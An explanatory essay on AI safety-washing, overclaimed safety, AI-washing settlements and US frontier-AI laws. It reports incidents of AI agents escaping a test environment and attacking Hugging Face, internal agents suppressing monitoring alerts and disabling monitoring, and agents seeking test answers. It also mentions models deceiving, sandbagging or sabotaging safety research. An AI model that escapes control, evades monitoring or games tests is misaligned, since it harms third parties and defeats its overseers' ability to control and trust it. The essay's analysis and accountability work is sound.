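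The opposing argument is that inviting an assessor gives a developer credibility before the assessor has found anything. A developer can announce that independent experts work in its offices, and the public may assume that they would stop a dangerous release. Gyges goes further, writing that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The November findings count against that suspicion, since a company that wanted a compliant evaluator didn't get one. But they don't show what would happen with a developer acting in bad faith. After its first pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time wouldn't have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

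Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. The November study is weakest on repeatability, because another team couldn't redo the analysis without the redacted data. METR's standing gives its judgment some weight, and the "about twice" figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, which is weaker evidence than a verified measurement but considerably stronger than Anthropic's own word.

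An independent assessment can also make claims that nobody assessed look credible. Anthropic could truthfully quote METR as agreeing that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and leave out the disagreement about the threshold. A vendor whose invoice agent runs on Claude could advertise that "independent experts have reviewed our model's safety". But METR looked at whether Anthropic's models might sabotage their developer or speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. It didn't measure payment errors, so a supplier can't learn from the vendor's claim whether the agent will pay the right account.

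## Safety-washing and documented overclaims

*Safety-washing* means giving an impression of safety stronger than the evidence or practice behind it. A vendor can do this without publishing a false sentence, for example by using METR's review to promote its invoice agent, which leaves suppliers believing that someone checked the payments.

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined after seeing hotels ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, when their real aim was often to save money. *Beware safety-washing*, an online essay, applies the idea to AI companies. A company might publicize its safety team but give it little power, or say "safety" when it only means that its chatbot avoids hateful language.

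Washing fewer towels does save water, so the hotel towel notices were accurate, but they misled guests who took one small practice as evidence of the hotel's overall environmental impact. The vendor of an AI agent that pays invoices could mislead customers in the same way by writing "we encrypt all bank details" under the headline "Safe payments". Encryption protects the details from thieves, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the wrong supplier.

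The essay also warns that safety-washing gives companies less reason to do safety work, since they can get the benefit of a "safe" label without it. It cites a food-marketing survey in which animal welfare and "natural" claims made more than half of consumers more interested in buying. If "safe" has a similar effect on buyers of AI agents, a vendor that spends money on testing could lose sales to one that spends it on advertising.

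### Lies, lucky guesses, broken promises and mistakes

Safety-washing overlaps with several other faults. Suppose the invoice firm advertises "fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand". If it has counted 20 wrong payments in a thousand, it is lying. If it has never counted, the claim is unsupported even if true, and it is still safety-washing because readers assume the number was measured.

Test results can't show in advance whether a firm will keep a promise. If a firm promises in January to publish its error count every quarter, the promise should be judged then on whether the firm intends to keep it and has the means to. If the firm stops publishing in July, it has broken the promise, and if it leaves the promise on its website, it is also safety-washing.

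An overclaim is an honest error only if the firm had decent evidence when it made the claim. For example, a firm might test its agent on 3,000 invoices and find no wrong payments because a bug in its scoring software hid five. The firm has good grounds for its claim until it discovers the bug, but if it keeps advertising the old figure after that, the error is no longer honest.

Companies can safety-wash or overclaim without intending to deceive. *Beware safety-washing* mentions a Forbes article that sorts companies that "wash" their AI ethics into four groups, from the ignorant to the brazen liars. Under US advertising law, a claim can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend it to be. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that companies may exaggerate without meaning to, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. Its example is PaLM, an older Google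 model. A reader who trusted the press release would have overrated PaLM relative to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, partly because PaLM did badly with a prompting technique that helps most models.

A definition of safety-washing that required intent would be hard to use, because outsiders can compare a claim with its evidence but can rarely see why a company made it. Since "washing" sounds like an accusation of deceit, a critic who can't show intent would do better to describe the gap between the claim and the evidence, for example by writing that the vendor claims payments are safe but cites a test of encryption as evidence. Intent matters more in choosing a remedy, because a careless company may only need someone to review its advertisements.

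### When capability passes for safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than a model's capabilities.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as math and reasoning, into one capability score per model. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. The paper then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score, with 100% meaning an identical order.

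Many safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Researchers used MT-Bench, which scores conversations by how well people would like the answers, as a measure of alignment, but it had a 78.7% correlation with a combined capability score. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a combined score contains less noise than a single test. A developer could have raised its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model, then advertised the result as a safety advance.

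A supplier might not care whether an agent pays fewer wrong accounts because of a safety program or because the model is more capable, since the supplier benefits either way. But the vendor misleads people if it credits a safety program that made no difference, or implies that the model is also harder to misuse. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems have fewer random accidents but could do more harm if misused.

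The models in that study are long out of date, and developers have since added tests on which newer models don't automatically do better, such as OpenAI's tests of whether a model mentions the obstacles it met. More recent complaints about safety-washing focus more on what developers leave unpublished than on what benchmarks measure.

### What agent developers leave out

The AI Agent Index is the most systematic record of those omissions. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in total. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

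The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information, although one version of the paper puts the number at 227. The gaps are concentrated in a few areas, including safety, where 135 of the 240 fields were empty in that version. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

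Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. According to the Cambridge announcement, 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

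HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, is typical of the enterprise products. HubSpot documents its SOC 2 compliance and names the firm that did its penetration testing, but does not publish the firm's methods or results.

Staufer and colleagues call the overall pattern "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but disclose the evidence selectively. Staufer said in the Cambridge announcement that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

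An empty field in the Index doesn't prove safety-washing. The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information, and "None" only when they confirmed that something didn't exist. A developer with "None found" under safety results may never have tested its agent, may have kept its results private, whether good or bad, or may have published them somewhere the researchers didn't look. A company that makes no safety claims also can't be safety-washing, however little it publishes.

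The Index records a reference to an AI safety framework for fifteen agents and disclosed internal safety results for only five, so at least ten have a framework reference but no disclosed results. The charge of safety-washing is more plausible for those agents, but to show that it is true of any one of them, someone would still have to read what the company told its customers and ask what they would take it to mean.

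Staufer also says that developers are "much more forthcoming" about what their agents can do than about safety. This may be true of product descriptions, but the difference is smaller for test results. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five, so most agents had neither. The paper's word "weaker" therefore seems right. The Index describes the market at the end of 2025, before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots.

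### Evaluation reports that don't explain their conclusions

A developer can publish test results without showing that they support its safety claim. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies reported scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety, or what score would have led them to a different conclusion.

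OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model on three simulated computer networks, although the earlier model had already passed two of them. In Zhao's terms, these claims lacked a decision rule.

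Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies didn't try hard enough to bring out what their models could do. Weak testing makes a model look safer when the claim is that it can't do something. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

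He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples of weak testing because public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. He also wrote that Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests didn't support it.

None of the companies appears to have replied to the critique publicly. One commenter on the critique thought the reports were mainly meant to look responsible, but added that outsiders can check some of the findings on public models. Within a few months, the three companies had changed their argument about biology, now saying that their strongest models might have dangerous capabilities and that safeguards would prevent misuse. This answered part of the criticism, but readers now needed evidence about the safeguards instead.

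Other reviews found gaps in what the reports disclose. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited. METR's later reviews of Anthropic do better by stating the terms of access and payment.

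### Cases that regulators settled

Regulators and lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI *AI-washing*, whether or not the claims involve safety. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC filed 13 such cases between 2024 and May 2026. In seven of the last eight, the company had made its claims to other businesses.

The table shows five FTC cases, one from the Texas attorney general and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers. All seven companies settled, so the fourth column gives the agency's account, which no court tested.

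| Company | Claim | Evidence it held | What the agency alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Too little to support the claim | The company overstated what the scanners could do | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision (FTC, 2024) | Its facial recognition has "zero gender or racial bias" | Training on about 100,000 faces, plus altered copies | Error rates differed between groups | Must have competent and reliable testing for its claims |
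| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its hospital software has a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The company's own metric | The rate was probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied | Must explain what such metrics mean and how it calculates them |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" can stand in for a human one | No test against a human lawyer's work | The claim was deceptive | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
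| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI uses clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this | The claim was false | $225,000 penalty |
| Growth Cave (FTC, 2026) | Its AI automates nearly all the work of running an online course | Software that left users to do much of the work by hand | The claim was false | May not misrepresent how AI improves a product |
| CMG (FTC, 2026) | Its AI listens to conversations near smart devices, with consent, to target advertisements | No such tool and no voice data | CMG resold email lists from data brokers | $930,000, shared with two other firms, under proposed orders |

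Evolv is the clearest example involving safety. According to Inside Global Tech, the FTC alleged that Evolv misrepresented its scanners as more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors. The FTC said evidence for AI claims is especially important where safety is involved. In one school, a student got a knife past a scanner and stabbed someone with it. PYMNTS reports that officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and its false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later offered a setting that detects more knives, but warned that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms.

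New York City also tried the scanners in its subway. The EFF reports that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false. These figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero bias", which a single difference in error rates between groups is enough to refute. The company also said that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that a photo couldn't fool the software. It claimed one of the highest accuracy rates in the industry, but Mondaq's *Face Value* reports that the software ranked outside the top 100 for accuracy in NIST's tests. The FTC has since made its order against the company final.

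The Pieces case is probably the most useful for companies that advertise error rates. A hospital that read "below 1 in 100,000" couldn't know which mistakes Pieces counted as severe, or who had looked for them. Even with a clear definition, supporting that rate would take about 300,000 independently checked summaries without a severe mistake, by the rule of three. The settlement didn't establish the true rate.

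The other four cases, like the one against Workado, are about performance or whether the AI existed at all. The SEC settled a similar case against a second adviser, Global Predictions, on the same day it settled Delphia's. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes Growth Cave's customers uploading their own advertisements and setting their own appointments, so that case is about missing features.

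None of these settlements concerns a claim that an AI agent will stay within its limits. The closest FTC case is probably the one against Air AI, which sold software meant to hold phone conversations in place of staff. That case, still pending in February 2026, is mostly about promised earnings and refunds. The lack of agent cases doesn't mean that claims about agents are accurate, because agents are new, "safe" is harder to disprove than "automates nearly 100%", and regulators tend to choose cases where customers clearly lost money.

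In the CMG case, the FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving CMG the marketing material that misled its customers. An invoice agent's vendor could face a similar charge if it gave its customers a brochure that falsely called the agent "certified safe" and they repeated the claim to suppliers.

### The allegations against Delve

Customers also rely on the firms that help vendors get certified. Delve is a startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026, an anonymous critic writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the startup "fakes compliance". The critic accused it of producing false evidence, writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without real checks, and telling clients they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements.

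The American Bazaar quotes DeepDelver's claim that the false evidence included board meetings and tests that never happened. One allegation, according to Chio, who runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

Delve disputed the allegations, saying that it gives customers templates and that independent auditors issue the reports. In April, Delve and Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed it, parted ways. Delve offered customers new audits, and its chief executive conceded that the company "fell short", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*.

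These events show that the people involved took the allegations seriously, but they don't establish that the allegations are true. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described them as allegations in May, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them by early December. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* reports that the AICPA has said it will act against its members if the auditors turn out to have broken professional standards, had no license or not enrolled in peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work. Lema, itself a vendor, argues that a new audit firm can sell reports for some time before its first peer review. The AICPA has also given peer reviewers guidance on the risks of SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

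Near-identical reports are suspicious but not conclusive, because SOC 2 reports follow a standard layout and small companies that use the same software may have similar controls. Delve's explanation about templates could account for matching policies, but not for records of a board meeting that never took place, if there were any. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence than the finished reports, because they should show who tested what and when, and whether the auditors reached conclusions before they had the evidence.

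IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones held liable. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor had bought its SOC 2 report through such a service and advertised it in good faith. If nobody had tested the controls, the vendor's claim would have been unsupported from the start, even though the vendor hadn't lied. Once the vendor learned of the allegations, it could no longer cite the report in good faith without checking how the auditor had done the work.

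### Faults that recur

Testing on the wrong population is one of the most common faults. Workado trained its detector on academic writing, but its customers used it on marketing text. IntelliVision altered copies of the same faces to make its training data look larger. The invoice agent's vendor could inflate a test set the same way, by changing only the amounts on 50 real invoices until it could truthfully advertise 3,000 test invoices.

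Undefined metrics are harder to spot because a precise number looks like good evidence. Readers couldn't tell what result would have counted against "severe" in Pieces' claim or "generally higher performance" in Anthropic's report. The invoice vendor could lower its error rate by not counting a payment to the wrong account as "wrong" if the bank recovers the money within a week.

None of the settlements in the table was based on a company stretching a certificate beyond its scope, possibly because such claims are usually accurate word for word. The Delve allegations are worse because, if true, the report would be unreliable even within its scope.

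Omission may be the hardest fault to prove, because every published sentence can be true. A weapons scanner can catch more knives if it also stops more people carrying laptops, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Similarly, the invoice vendor could cut wrong payments almost to zero by making its agent refuse every invoice that looked slightly unusual. The vendor could then advertise an excellent error rate without mentioning that many suppliers were still waiting to be paid.

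## Lawsuits and laws on developers' safety statements

The AI-washing settlements all concerned products and services that companies sold. Developers also make public statements about much larger dangers, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and three US states have now passed laws about those statements. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025.

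### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law mostly leaves the content to the company, so one developer can promise much more than another, but the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The company may change the framework but must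 publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks that their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban covers more than advertising, so a company couldn't avoid it simply by putting a false statement in a research post, though it could still argue that the US Constitution protects the post.

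SB 53's ban on false statements doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer states that its bioweapon filters cover all traffic, then discovers a gap like the one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The exception would probably protect the developer if it had believed the statement and had a sensible way of checking it. Honest belief wouldn't be enough if the developer had never checked, so its evidence matters. SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove that the exception applies.

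Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty provision doesn't mention them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers weakened the bill through amendments that added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

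The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of what can go wrong with an ordinary agent. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
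- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 wouldn't cover a false claim that the invoice agent rarely pays the wrong supplier, even if a large frontier developer made it. The agent can pay out at most $50 million a day without approval, so it would need at least 20 days to lose $1 billion, even if every payment went to the wrong account. A mistake about bank details also isn't theft.

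### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and the act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has almost the same definitions, ban on false statements and good-faith exception as SB 53.

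New York is stricter in other respects. A large developer's first violation can cost up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovery. New York's frameworks must also describe "in detail" how a company handles each matter, and large developers must register with a new state office that can write further rules. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

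Illinois followed with a similar law, which contains the same ban and is the only one of the three to require yearly independent audits of large developers' compliance, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). These audits could provide outside evidence for the claim "we follow our safety framework", although a company that promised little would pass more easily.

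### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement over one OpenAI release shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place, Fortune (2026) reports.

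The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this promise and therefore violated SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that the model's cybersecurity rating required safeguards to keep it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, but that OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented them before the release. OpenAI had listed other safeguards, including safety training, automated monitoring and a trusted-access program for advanced capabilities.

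OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the release as a case of "evading the rules" and argues that companies tend to set aside a safety commitment when it conflicts with shipping a model.

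In Zhao's terms, the framework lacked a clear decision rule, and OpenAI supplied one only when it released the model. Even under OpenAI's interpretation, it is unclear whether the model has long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI advertises that GPT-5.3-Codex can take on "long-running tasks" involving research and tool use. That ability may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but an outsider can't judge this without knowing which test separates the two.

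The good-faith exception might not settle the matter either, because it covers reasonable statements, such as the one about activating safeguards, but not a company's failure to follow its framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's interpretation, and the Preparedness Framework is the one SB 53 makes binding, OpenAI could be liable for the release even if it sincerely believed it had complied. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, a note in a system card might not be enough, because SB 53 requires the company to publish the modified framework and justify the change.

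### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over agents it was testing and had not released to customers. In July, agents running on experimental models had escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

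OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and that the company misled the public about its precautions, but neither allegation has been proven.

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes several assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave. The table lists each assurance with the most directly relevant allegations.

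| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
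| It tested models in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage | It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards in experiments, and failed to follow its own internal policies |

The introduction paraphrases these assurances, and OpenAI's exact words will matter. A company whose monitoring missed an attack could still truthfully say "We monitor our models", but it would find a claim of "constant oversight" much harder to defend.

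Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. A reader who saw only the public figure would have underestimated the total by about two thirds. But neither count gives a failure rate without the number of test runs, and the two might be based on different definitions of losing control.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

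The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the public shares. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, but plaintiffs can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other laws.

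Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. If it counted a million misled users instead, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

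OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports his statement that since the attack OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. These steps could lead a court to order less, but they can't show that OpenAI's assurances before July were accurate.

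OpenAI later said that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but many readers would have taken OpenAI's statement to mean that nobody's data was affected.

### Why the case matters for deployed agents

The July attack is weak evidence about how often OpenAI's released agents get out of control, because the state alleges that OpenAI gives its public models safeguards that it leaves out of experiments. The case is more relevant to what companies may claim about monitoring. If a court finds that OpenAI misled customers by promising robust monitoring while missing weeks of warning signs, a vendor that advertises round-the-clock monitoring of its invoice agent could face similar claims over missed alerts.

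Bonta also cites a problem with agents already in use inside OpenAI. Boone reports that the company disclosed in early October that such agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This case is closer to a customer's situation than an escape from a test is, though these agents still worked inside the developer's own systems.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents in the attack wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Under either explanation, a developer releasing a model couldn't safely cite the resulting scores as evidence of what the model can do, because an agent that gets outside information about a test may score well without having the ability being tested.

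### The suits over ChatGPT

Other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which the public already uses. At least eight had sued by mid-November, according to Boone. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. They also object that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

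Florida's suit, filed in June, alleges that OpenAI played down dangerous errors and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is suing for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

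These cases concern a chatbot's conversations more than an agent's actions, but they could help establish what a developer promises ordinary users by calling a product "safe". A state can also bring a deception case over harm to individual users, even when that harm falls far below SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

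### What a plaintiff would have to prove

The laws require different kinds of proof, and each leaves some claims about ordinary agents uncovered.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | Gap for ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|
| FTC reasonable-basis rule | The company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim | A court may treat "safe" as too vague; private parties can't enforce the rule |
| SB 53 or RAISE, false statements | The statement was materially false or misleading, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply | Covers only frontier developers and catastrophic risk |
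| SB 53 or RAISE, broken framework | A large developer didn't do what its framework promised | The company chooses most of its promises, and they need only address catastrophic risk |
| California Unfair Competition Law, deception | The claim was likely to deceive the public | A private plaintiff usually has to prove that an unsupported claim is false |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares | A wrong payment usually harms one supplier |

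If the invoice agent's vendor advertised an error rate it had never measured, the FTC could act on the missing evidence alone, but a customer suing in California would have to establish the actual error rate to prove the claim false. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a state appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove an advertising claim false and can't win just by showing that the advertiser had no evidence. But state law lets California's attorney general and other prosecutors demand the evidence behind an advertisement.

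A broken promise can be easier to prove than a false claim of safety. If the vendor promised that a person would confirm every change of bank details, a single unconfirmed change would break that promise, and the customer wouldn't have to show how safe the agent was overall. It would be much harder to prove that the vendor broke a promise to "follow industry best practices." SB 53 wouldn't help in either case unless the vendor was also a large frontier developer and had put the promise in its framework. Nothing requires that framework to discuss wrong payments.

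The strictest new rules therefore apply to the developer that trained the model, while the furniture maker that tells suppliers its agent is safe is subject only to general law. An unpaid supplier could still sue for the money it was owed, but its claim would rest on the invoice, and it could win without anyone examining whether the furniture maker had grounds for calling its agent safe.

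## How much evidence to require and how to word the claim

A furniture maker that tells its suppliers "our invoice agent is safe" will find no rule that says how much evidence it needs. One answer is to require more evidence when more could go wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Readers rely on safety claims that they can't check.
2. Anyone who makes an objective claim implies that they have grounds for it.
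3. The grounds should be stronger if a false claim would do more harm, or if the claim covers more.

If these hold, a firm needs fairly little evidence to mention its payment limit but a great deal to call the agent "safe".

### Testing the premises

Companies seem to expect readers to rely on their claims. The FTC reasons that advertisers presumably wouldn't make claims they thought customers would ignore. Readers' ability to check those claims varies more. Suppliers can't check them, but a business considering the agent could first run 200 of its own invoices through it. The buyer will almost certainly notice if the agent gets one payment in 20 wrong, but has an 82% chance of seeing no errors if it gets one in a thousand wrong. Even careful buyers therefore depend on the vendor's word about rare failures.

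The second premise is already part of US advertising law for products a company sells. It also fits ordinary speech, since "this bridge is safe, but I have no idea whether it is" sounds like a contradiction. A hedged claim such as "We think our agent makes few mistakes" weakens the implication but still suggests that someone has checked. The furniture maker isn't selling its agent, so for its statement to suppliers this premise is closer to an ethical norm than to settled law.

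The third premise combines two ideas. Breadth matters because "safe" could cover wrong payments, leaked bank details and invoices that the agent wrongly refuses to pay, and a failure in any of these could make the claim false. Harm matters because mistakes have costs. Suppose a true claim benefits readers by *B*, a false one costs them *H*, and the claim has a probability *p* of being true. Publishing it helps readers on average only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

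*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

If a false claim would harm readers nine times as much as a true one would help them, the firm should be more than 90% sure of the claim before making it. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the firm should be more than 99% sure.

This is also a reason not to demand too much evidence. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) describes how the FTC traditionally weighed the harm of allowing false claims against the harm of blocking true ones. In 1984 Kellogg claimed that high-fiber diets could reduce the risk of cancer. The Food and Drug Administration objected, but the FTC and the National Cancer Institute supported the company and prevailed. The paper argues that requiring the kind of proof required for drugs deprives consumers of useful information when applied to such claims.

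A firm that estimates *H* for itself has a reason to choose a low number, because its suppliers bear most of the harm. An outside scale would help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. It classifies reading a file as having no side effects and moving funds as irreversible, so the furniture maker couldn't treat its agent as low-risk.

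The Pfizer factors already include the type of claim and the consequences if it is false. Treating breadth as a separate reason for more evidence, and applying the argument to firms that don't sell the agent, would go beyond current US law.

### Would companies stop talking?

If the law punished every false claim, even when the company had been careful, companies would be safest publishing nothing. Suppliers would then be spared exaggerated claims, but they would also lose accurate information about payment limits.

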